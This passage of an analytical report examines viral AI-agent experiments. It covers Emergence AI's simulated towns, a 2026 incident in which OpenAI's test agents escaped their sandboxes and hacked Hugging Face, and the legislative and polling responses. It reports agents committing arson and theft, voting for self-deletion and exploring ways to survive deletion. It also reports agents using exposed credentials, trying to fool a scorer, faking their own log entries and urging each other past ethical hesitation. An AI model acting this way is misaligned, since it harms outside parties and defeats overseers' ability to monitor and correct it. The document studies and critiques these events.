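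### One published run and a missing comparison

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" with broadly similar results, but it published figures from only one run of each. If "several" means three, a world that collapses in half of its runs would still collapse in all three one time in eight. The company used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, and the paper says its results are not a ranking.

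The most useful missing comparison was a run of the same town with neutral instructions, with the same models and shortage of credits but no encouragement to seek dominance and conflict. If Gemini's agents had still committed hundreds of crimes, the result would be much stronger evidence about Gemini itself.

In the mixed world, it is also hard to separate the model's effect from the role's, because the company gave Gemini three of the more provocative roles. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. Flora's instructions suggested destabilizing rivals, and Mira's job was to run social experiments on the others. The third Gemini agent was the conflict mediator, whose role description was the only one to mention physical confrontations, yet violations made up 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% of Flora's. Neither the model nor the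 role fully explains that difference, and a single run can't rule out chance.

The company claims that safe agents can "learn" unsafe behavior from their neighbors, which it calls normative drift. Its main example is a Claude agent named Kade, which broke no rules in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were the only violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents there.

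Kade may have picked up bad habits from its neighbors, but it may just have retaliated against an arsonist. Nobody burned any homes in the Claude world, so comparing the two worlds can't show which explanation is right. Emergence AI could test them by staging the same fires in a town where every agent runs on Claude.

### Mira's vote to delete itself

The company recorded that Mira also cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict quoted the company as calling this the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate".

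The logs show that the vote took place, and a business would want to know if its agents might vote to switch themselves off. The motive is harder to establish. The prompt had told Mira that it was a resident of a civilization and could die, and a language model can easily write a tragic farewell for such a character. Mira's diary is therefore weak evidence of its motives, as ChaosGPT's tweets were.

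### The September simulation

A second season, Emergence World 2, was under way by July 6, when Journal du Net interviewed the company's founder in *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). 杨 reported the results in September in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The season lasted 16 days and had seven identical worlds, each run by different AI agents. The models included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

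This time the researchers introduced "black swan" events, including phishing attacks (messages that trick the recipient into giving something away) and disinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it, then voted to "kill" another agent. If the rules were the same as in May, this means they passed a proposal to remove that agent from the town.

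The company also said that the agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their activities and developed a language that human observers struggled to understand. A shorter report on the same site, 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, credits Bloomberg and gives much the same account. Neither report includes a sample of the language or identifies the models that used it. The language may have been a code or simply jargon. In the first simulation, agents in the mixed world had already welcomed a proposed newcomer as an improvement to the town's "Byzantine fault tolerance", a term from computer engineering.

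When the agents thought people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. It is unclear from the reports whether the agents only discussed this or took any steps. In the first simulation, the prompt gave every agent the ultimate goal "to live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". If the company kept that line, agents that looked for a way to survive were close to following instructions.

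The vote based on false information is probably the more useful finding. It resembles the weakness that made OpenClaw risky, because in both cases an agent acts on text from an unreliable source. But the reports don't include results by model or how often agents were misled by the false information, so it's impossible to judge which models were more careful.

### The company's case for long simulations

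Emergence AI argues that most tests of agents consist of a short task and a score, while businesses want agents that run for weeks alongside other companies' agents. Small changes in behavior might add up over that time, and a model that is safe alone might behave differently in a group.

This is a sensible reason to run long tests, and the May results partly support it. The software that searched the logs for violations flagged nothing in the Claude world until April 7, the tenth day of the records, so a one-week test would have missed the lying. Kade's thefts also came on the tenth day.

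Other results didn't take weeks to appear. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. In the Grok world, however, the first punches came within hours, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. According to the paper itself, each world's outcome was essentially settled within the first week. A longer run of the same town can't show whether agents would do the same in the real world, which is the question in the article's headline.

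The company concluded from the simulation that neural networks alone cannot reliably constrain such agents, and that "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software mathematically proven to meet a specification, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. The company builds agent systems for businesses, so it also benefits commercially if customers believe that a model needs extra safeguards.

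Akkil and colleagues correctly argue that software that blocks an action is more reliable than an instruction not to take it. But neither simulation is reported to have compared agents with and without verified safeguards, and the company could have prevented every fire in the May simulation by leaving out the arson tool.

### Crime sprees and a Valentine's Day party

Emergence AI's press record, *Emergence coverage*, lists 47 pieces about the first simulation, including a Guardian story whose headline described an arson spree by an "AI Bonnie and Clyde". Many headlines singled out Grok. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* said in its headline that Grok "Oversaw a Crime Spree", and IFLScience's headline called the model Elon Musk's Grok (Felton, in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*). Yet Gemini's agents committed crimes at almost the same rate, about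 46 a day, and did so for 15 days, compared with four for Grok's. Musk's fame may explain why Grok got more attention.

Some reports overstated the results. Shaastra wrote of the five worlds that "The result each time was chaos", but all ten Claude agents survived without committing a crime. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, described the agents as "advanced", but the company had chosen smaller models to save money. On November 21, six months after the first results, Sciencing still told readers that the researchers "Didn't Expect What Happened Next" (Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*). The researchers had built the arson tool themselves, although they may not have expected the details of what happened.

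An earlier simulated town got a much gentler reception. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, filled a small virtual town called Smallville with 25 characters run by a language model. To find out whether such characters could behave believably, they asked people to compare the full version with versions that lacked parts of its memory and planning system. Emergence World had no equivalent comparison. In Smallville's best-known episode, which reporters mostly found charming, the researchers gave one character the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The characters spread the invitation, and several turned up at the right time.

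Both the models and the simulated towns changed between Smallville in 2023 and Emergence World in 2026. Unlike agents in Emergence World, those in Smallville did not have to earn credits to stay alive and had no tool for arson. Smallville's researchers suggested a party, and the agents held one. Emergence AI gave its agents the means to punch, steal and set fires, and agents running on some models did so. Emergence World also produced gentler scenes, which made poorer headlines. In the mixed world, a Claude agent laid 47 bricks on a monument to agents that had died, and the survivors wrote a letter welcoming a newcomer who never arrived.

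### An "incident" in an OECD database

Emergence World seems to have had little official use. The closest example is the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated database entry with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. It classified the May simulation as an "incident" because the agents had damaged "virtual communities and property". Another AI-generated entry in the same database had classified coverage of Anthropic's blackmail test as a "hazard", although that test was no more fictional than the simulation.

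## The Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. Their target was also real, whereas the agents in Emergence World had burned down simulated buildings with a tool the researchers gave them. OpenAI's test was private, so there were no screenshots to share, and it became news only because the agents attacked another company.

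### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the hack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

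Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that nonprofit and one from Redwood Research, gives the test developers' own estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be hacked in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

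(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other.

This is relevant to the main criticism of Anthropic's blackmail test, that the researchers had deliberately left Claude no acceptable way to avoid replacement. ExploitGym accidentally put agents in a similar position. The agents could still have reported that the task was impossible, just as Claude could have accepted replacement, but OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up.

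### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when it was training several research models. Agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. But the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.

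On July 8 an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10 one of them posted Hugging Face login details it had found exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents switched from other projects to attacking the company, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. About 700 had taken part by the time Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

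Agents then resumed attacking OpenAI's own research network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of part of it. Staff began stopping the tests only after a security alert that day.

### What the agents were after

According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how a flag was obtained, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

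Some agents also faked entries in the records of their own actions. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always as small and obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning about the faked entries concerned the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

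The break-in is very strong evidence that a capable agent with a mundane goal may knowingly harm an outsider to reach it, but weak evidence that AI agents are hostile to humans. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. METR also reports that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, but those agents had by then spent hours helping one another cheat.

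The 700 agents influenced one another's decisions. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The agents' behavior is therefore weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. Moltbook's rebellious replies were weak evidence for the same reason, but in the break-in the mutual influence was itself a danger. If each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%, and the others then only have to find it.

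The agents were also running under unusual conditions. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to assume ordinary users' agents behave this way. OpenAI's own oversight is less reassuring, because the company had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

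METR's evidence is far better than a screenshot, but it has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could study, gave them six days on its premises, and could redact anything that wasn't public. They couldn't run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read them. The investigators noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. These limits cast much more doubt on the account of what the agents were trying to do than on the number of agents on the board.

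### How the story changed

At first nobody outside OpenAI knew that the attack had come from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company didn't know which model was involved and assumed that an attacker was behind it. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the news as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

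OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on July 21, in an announcement with a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to get the test solutions. The next day, the German broadcaster DW ran the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), although OpenAI's announcement hadn't used the word "rogue".

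The announcement also said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters soon reported the company had failed to notice it for about a week. The dates OpenAI gave in August support the Reuters report. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

On July 28, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which a writer for Fortune (2026) compared to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The same day, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. In early August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and had compromised the company's own systems after July 13.

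After OpenAI and METR published their reports on August 26, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported about 700 attackers instead of one or two. The reports also made the motive look more complicated, although OpenAI's account that day still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

Later summaries introduced new errors. In September, Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reported that 1,200 agents had hacked Hugging Face, but METR counted about 500 of those only as users of the message board. The first accounts of the break-in had understated what happened. Later reporting on the viral experiments, by contrast, usually made the agents look less impressive, as when the shutdown of Facebook's chatbots proved to be routine.

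### The dispute over "rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it gives a machine human traits, and one that is "great for clickbait headlines" but obscures important issues. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) identifies the most important of these, human responsibility. It argues that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think that agents act on their own may overlook those who built and ran them. (The magazine's editors weren't convinced. Less than three weeks later they ran Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.)

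People made the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI chose to test hacking with the filters off, gave agents tasks that none of its models had solved, and restarted the tests after a warning. It describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate about the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the human decisions that preceded it.

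The think tank CEPA goes further, arguing that AI doesn't "go rogue" at all and that the trouble is an engineering problem. It compares AI with self-driving cars, which make mistakes such as stopping suddenly. The comparison doesn't fit this case well, because a car that brakes for no reason isn't working around anyone's controls. These agents were told to use only the specified weakness, but they divided up the work, recruited helpers and kept going after writing that they were out of bounds.

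Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". One can share her alarm without believing that the agents resented their makers. Hundreds of them coordinated without permission and broke into a company, which the word "malfunction" describes poorly. "Rogue" is a fair word for what the agents did, as long as nobody takes it as an explanation of why they did it.

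Using the word "rogue" did not stop at least some legislators from blaming the company as well as the agents. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members wrote to OpenAI on August 10 about a "rogue AI model". The same letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), called for a full investigation of OpenAI's culpability.

### Letters, bills and a lawsuit

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared two days after OpenAI's admission. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its sponsors were Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu said in a statement that the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. But the bill already had revenue thresholds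 and a scale of daily fines, and legislators seldom settle such details in two days, so the break-in probably helped launch a bill that was already under way.

A shutdown order would have done little during the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. The bill's requirement that companies report incidents would have been more relevant.

On July 31, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee responded to the break-in by asking OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They also cited Hugging Face's first report that commercial AI models had refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from hackers. Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model instead. The advocacy group Public Citizen also responded that day, calling for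 a congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

Fifteen state attorneys general went further on August 3. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). Their letter described a single agent trying to steal an answer key, which was the best public account at the time. Companies use such tests to find out what a model can do before releasing it, so stopping them would leave OpenAI knowing less about its models. But OpenAI had just shown that a badly contained test can cause the kind of damage it is meant to help companies foresee.

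Casar's letter asked 23 questions and requested the logs. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. In a second letter (Representative Casar's office, 2026), he called the reply insufficient and complained that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for public release. He was right that METR's investigation had been narrow. He also wrote that agents had tried to alter logs "to avoid detection", which suggests they were hiding from people, but METR had found that they were trying to fool the scorer.

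Two senators opened separate inquiries in September. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating the breach. CyberScoop quoted him as calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless". In a letter, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised newer evidence that agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

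Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), cites "the recent Hugging Face incident". The bill would have the standards institute NIST write guidance on finding, identifying and controlling the agents on an organization's network. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, this guidance would cover tamper-proof logs. Such logs are more useful when agents fake their own records. However, the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, and the bill mainly addresses companies that don't know which agents they have, whereas OpenAI knew it was running these agents but didn't know what they were doing.

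California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, so the Commission's interest extends beyond Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

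| Date (2026) | Response | Status or deadline | Where the incident comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Unveiled | Lieu's statement; drafting probably began earlier |
| July 31 | House subcommittee letter | Briefing requested | Subject of the letter |
| August 3 | Letter from 15 attorneys general | Tells OpenAI to preserve its records and halt such tests | Subject of the letter |
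| August 10 | Letter from Casar and 28 others | Answered August 31; Casar asked again September 2 | Main subject, with other failed tests |
| September 9 | Blumenthal's letter | Answers due September 24 | Cited, with later evidence |
| September 9 | Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Introduced | Sponsor's press release |
| September 10 (reported) | Hawley's investigation | Answers due October 1 | Main subject, with existential risk |
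| November 16 | California's lawsuit | Filed | Central allegation |
| December 4 (reported) | European Commission investigations | Planned | One of several incidents at two companies |

The deadlines for the two senators come from TechSpot.

Most of this activity consists of questions. Axios wrote in September that Washington had been slow to respond and that other AI bills had made little progress. OpenAI made the largest immediate changes, pausing some training, tightening its sandboxes and keeping its biggest planned training run of this kind on hold.

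### Why officials reacted more strongly

None of the earlier cases led to anything like this in the United States. The Facebook and ChaosGPT stories led to no visible official action, and the blackmail test led to some questions at a hearing. Ro Khanna, who asked about mandatory outside checks at that hearing, also signed Casar's letter. OpenClaw comes closest, since several governments issued warnings and some Chinese state bodies banned it.

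The reaction to the break-in makes more sense as a response to its signal value than to the harm it caused, much like the reaction to the small release of radiation at Three Mile Island. The known damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials, and the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Ordinary hackers have stolen far more from other companies without prompting talk of existential risk. Real harm must still be part of the explanation, since attorneys general would have little basis for threatening a company over a fire in a simulated town.

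Having a company to hold responsible also mattered. Every letter to OpenAI was addressed to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who could be asked for logs and threatened with penalties. OpenClaw was free software running on thousands of people's own computers, so officials mostly gave advice to its users. The official responses came after OpenAI had identified itself, which fits this explanation, but this is weak evidence because only five days, including a weekend, separated Hugging Face's disclosure from OpenAI's admission.

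The kill switch bill and the letters of July 31, August 3 and August 10 all came before METR's report, so the investigators' evidence can't have prompted this first wave of responses. But unlike with Moltbook, officials already had two companies that agreed on the basic facts, one of which was admitting fault. The August reports then helped keep attention on the break-in. Casar's second letter relied on METR's figures, and Hawley said he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence".

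Attention to AI was also high before and during the scandal, so the scandal's own effect is hard to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on August 4 that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorized actions against real targets, and Casar cited this alongside the break-in in his first letter. Hawley mentioned in his letter public warnings by AI researchers that same week. He might have investigated OpenAI without them, but he chose to investigate the hack together with "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products."

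## What opinion surveys show

The Hugging Face break-in prompted letters, bills and a lawsuit, but it is much harder to show that the break-in or any of the viral experiments changed the American public's views of AI. Surveys found that worry about AI jumped in 2023, eased on some measures by 2024, and returned in 2025 and 2026. Comparing the dates of the surveys and the cases rules out a few large effects, but it can't rule out small ones or explain why opinion moved.

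### Seven polls about the end of the human race

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The table adds together those who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Interviews | Concerned | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% | Two days before the ChaosGPT video |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% | The week after the video |
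| November 20, 2023 | 43% | Seven months after the video |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% | Six months before Anthropic's blackmail test |
| March 2025 | 37% | Two months before the test |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% | Five weeks after the test |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% | Two months after Moltbook opened |

Of the viral experiments, ChaosGPT has the best-timed surveys. YouGov (2023) interviewed 20,810 adults two days before the video appeared and another 1,000 in the week after it, with the same result. But this is a poor test of whether ChaosGPT frightened people, because the video had only about 119,000 views after a week. Even if every viewer had been a different American adult, fewer than one adult in 2,000 would have seen it. Several of the news articles that spread the story came out on April 11 or 12, as the second survey's interviews were ending.

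YouGov also changed the survey between the two polls, after critics suggested that it had primed people in the first by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second, YouGov asked about extinction earlier, listed eight other possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The total stayed at 46%. AI ranked fifth among the possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics and climate change.

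Before YouGov named any cause, only 43% of the same people were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. This is inconsistent, since extinction caused by AI is one form of human extinction. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the broader outcome that includes it. Naming a danger may therefore raise concern by a few percentage points.

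Support for a six-month pause in AI development fell after the ChaosGPT video, from 69% to 61% among respondents given the same wording in each poll. Only about a third of the second sample saw that wording, and the first poll came right after the open letter that proposed the pause, so the fall may have had nothing to do with ChaosGPT. It doesn't support the idea that the video alarmed the country.

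Concern about extinction then declined. YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned in November, and Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% from a YouGov survey a year later. If ChaosGPT had frightened many people, the effect did not last.

### How big a change has to be

A survey's result depends partly on who happens to be in the sample. The margin of error describes how far chance alone is likely to move it. If the margin is 4 points, about 95 out of 100 repeated surveys would land within 4 points of the figure that a survey of everybody would produce. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a particular answer, the margin is

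1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,099 people for its April figure of 45%. The sample size alone implies a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, but YouGov reported 3.8 because it weighted the answers, which makes the estimate less precise. Weighting counts some people more than others so that the sample matches the population.

A comparison between two polls has a larger margin than either, because chance affects both. If their margins are a and b, the margin of the difference is √(a² + b²). The June 2025 poll had a margin of about 4 points, so for the rise from 43% to 45%, the period in which Moltbook appeared, the margin is

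√(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.5 points.

The true change could be anything from a fall of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 7 or 8. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is just large enough to be statistically significant, if the March poll had the same margin of error as the June one.

These margins of error account only for random sampling error. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys. If they differ from the rest of the public in ways that weighting doesn't correct, every figure in the series could be wrong by a similar amount. This would distort the individual figures more than the trend.

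A viral experiment could also have an effect too small for these polls to detect. Suppose a quarter of adults heard about Moltbook, and hearing about it made 10% of them newly concerned. Even with these fairly large hypothetical numbers, the national share of concerned adults would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. Each survey would need about 5,000 respondents for a change of that size to exceed the margin of error.

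### The rise in 2025

Anthropic's blackmail test seems more likely than ChaosGPT to have shifted public opinion. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose 6 points between March and June 2025, a period when the test was in the headlines. But other events in those months could have caused the rise, and the same survey contains reasons to doubt that one experiment was responsible.

Americans had been growing more pessimistic about AI for months before Anthropic published its blackmail test. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 41% in April. It reached 47% in June, after the test was published, so the test may have contributed. Over the spring, however, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes also rose, from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about people spending less time together face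 to face rose from 41% to 46%. A general souring on AI explains all three increases, including the last two, which a story about an AI blackmailing an engineer doesn't explain.

To find out whether a viral AI agent experiment changed people's views, researchers would have to compare people who had heard about it with similar people who hadn't. Even then, people who follow AI news may already have been more worried about AI. Randomly choosing who reads about the experiment would avoid this problem, but ordinary opinion polls don't do that.

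### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again on June 22–28, 2026. Pew first asked the question in 2021, too late to measure any reaction to Facebook's chatbots.

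ChatGPT is a far more plausible cause of the rise in concern about AI than AutoGPT or ChaosGPT, which both appeared in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by July 2023, 18% of adults, or more than 40 million people, had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which also suggests a cause that reached nearly everybody.

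The lack of change after 2023 is more informative. Concern ended the period where it had started, even though the blackmail test, Moltbook, the OpenClaw warnings and the first results from Emergence World all came during that time. People were paying attention to AI, and the share who had heard or read a lot about it grew from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in February 2026, though Pew shortened that question in 2026.

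The national figure hides opposite shifts by age. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The question is also about AI in daily life, so someone who had just become afraid of agents escaping human control, but who liked having a chatbot plan dinner, might reasonably answer "equally both", and the trend would not show their new fear.

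### What came to mind three weeks after Moltbook

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, about three weeks after Moltbook opened. It asked them to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Of those surveyed, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents.

Many people may have noticed Moltbook even though few named it. Driverless cars also scored below 0.5%, and Americans have certainly heard of those. Each person gave only one first association, which shows the example they recalled most easily. Someone who had read about Moltbook that morning could still answer "ChatGPT" because they used it at work every day. An answer like "those bots with their own religion" might also have been counted under chatbots, robots or social media, depending on who sorted the responses.

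To measure awareness, a survey has to ask people what they have heard of. Caltech researchers asked registered voters which technology companies they had heard of and included an invented one called Moros. Only 1.8% claimed to know it, so the answers about real companies were probably honest. A similar question about Moltbook, listed alongside a made-up website, would have shown how far the story had spread.

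Pew's result still helps interpret the other polls. Most people asked about "AI" that month were probably not thinking of agents, so general questions about AI are an imprecise way to detect worry about agents. The 8% figure cannot show whether Moltbook made people think of science fiction more often, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### The same people, asked twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and again between June 16 and July 19. Of these, 1,241 took part both times. The first Emergence World headlines and several of the government warnings about OpenClaw came between the two rounds.

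The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of respondents expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%. The plausible range for the change is from a 7-point fall to a 2-point rise, or from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise among people who answered both times. Under either estimate, the arson in a simulated town did not produce a large increase in pessimism.

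The survey could detect a change of opinion, since it recorded opposition to building data centers nearby rising from 49% to 61% in the same four months. People can see a data center from the road, and it may affect their electricity bills.

These interviews can't reveal much about the Hugging Face break-in, because they ended two days before OpenAI admitted its role.

Other surveys found that opinion worsened in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of respondents thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while the share who thought it did more good than harm fell to 9%. But the share who saw more harm than good had been 40% in 2023, so the rise roughly reversed two years of improvement. Far too many other events also happened between the 2025 and 2026 surveys to isolate Moltbook's effect.

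Alarming answers do not always mean that people treat the subject as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the beginning of June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A legislator reading that poll would have little reason to expect angry calls about AI risk.

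### After the break-in

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought that AI in the United States was developing too fast, according to a poll reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28.

The AP-NORC figure is one point higher than the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was advancing "too quickly", but the two questions don't compare well. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while AP-NORC's three main answers account for almost everyone. Among people who gave an opinion, the AP-NORC figure is ten points lower than Pew's, at 65% against 75%. Neither difference shows whether the break-in changed opinion, because nobody knows what Pew's undecided respondents would have answered if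 pushed.

Wording can matter much more than this. On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, compared with YouGov's 45% in April. The difference does not necessarily mean that concern rose sharply, because a similar gap had appeared between polls taken a month apart the previous summer. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) put concern about "AI dominating humans" at 69%, after YouGov's 43% the month before. Verasight asked about domination rather than extinction, and it offered three degrees of concern and one unconcerned option, whereas YouGov offered two of each.

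There is better evidence that worry was growing that autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a poll from September 18–21. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared September with 2023. Concern about extinction had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%.

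Politics probably played a part in this, since a frightening event by itself should have frightened some conservatives too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down, which even leaders of AI companies were making, and that data centers had become an issue in major election campaigns. The comparison with 2023 also doesn't show when liberals changed their minds, and some may have done so well before July.

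The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on Quinnipiac's September results, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The worry about human misuse matches what happened with ChaosGPT better than it matches the headlines about it.

### Jobs and everyday use

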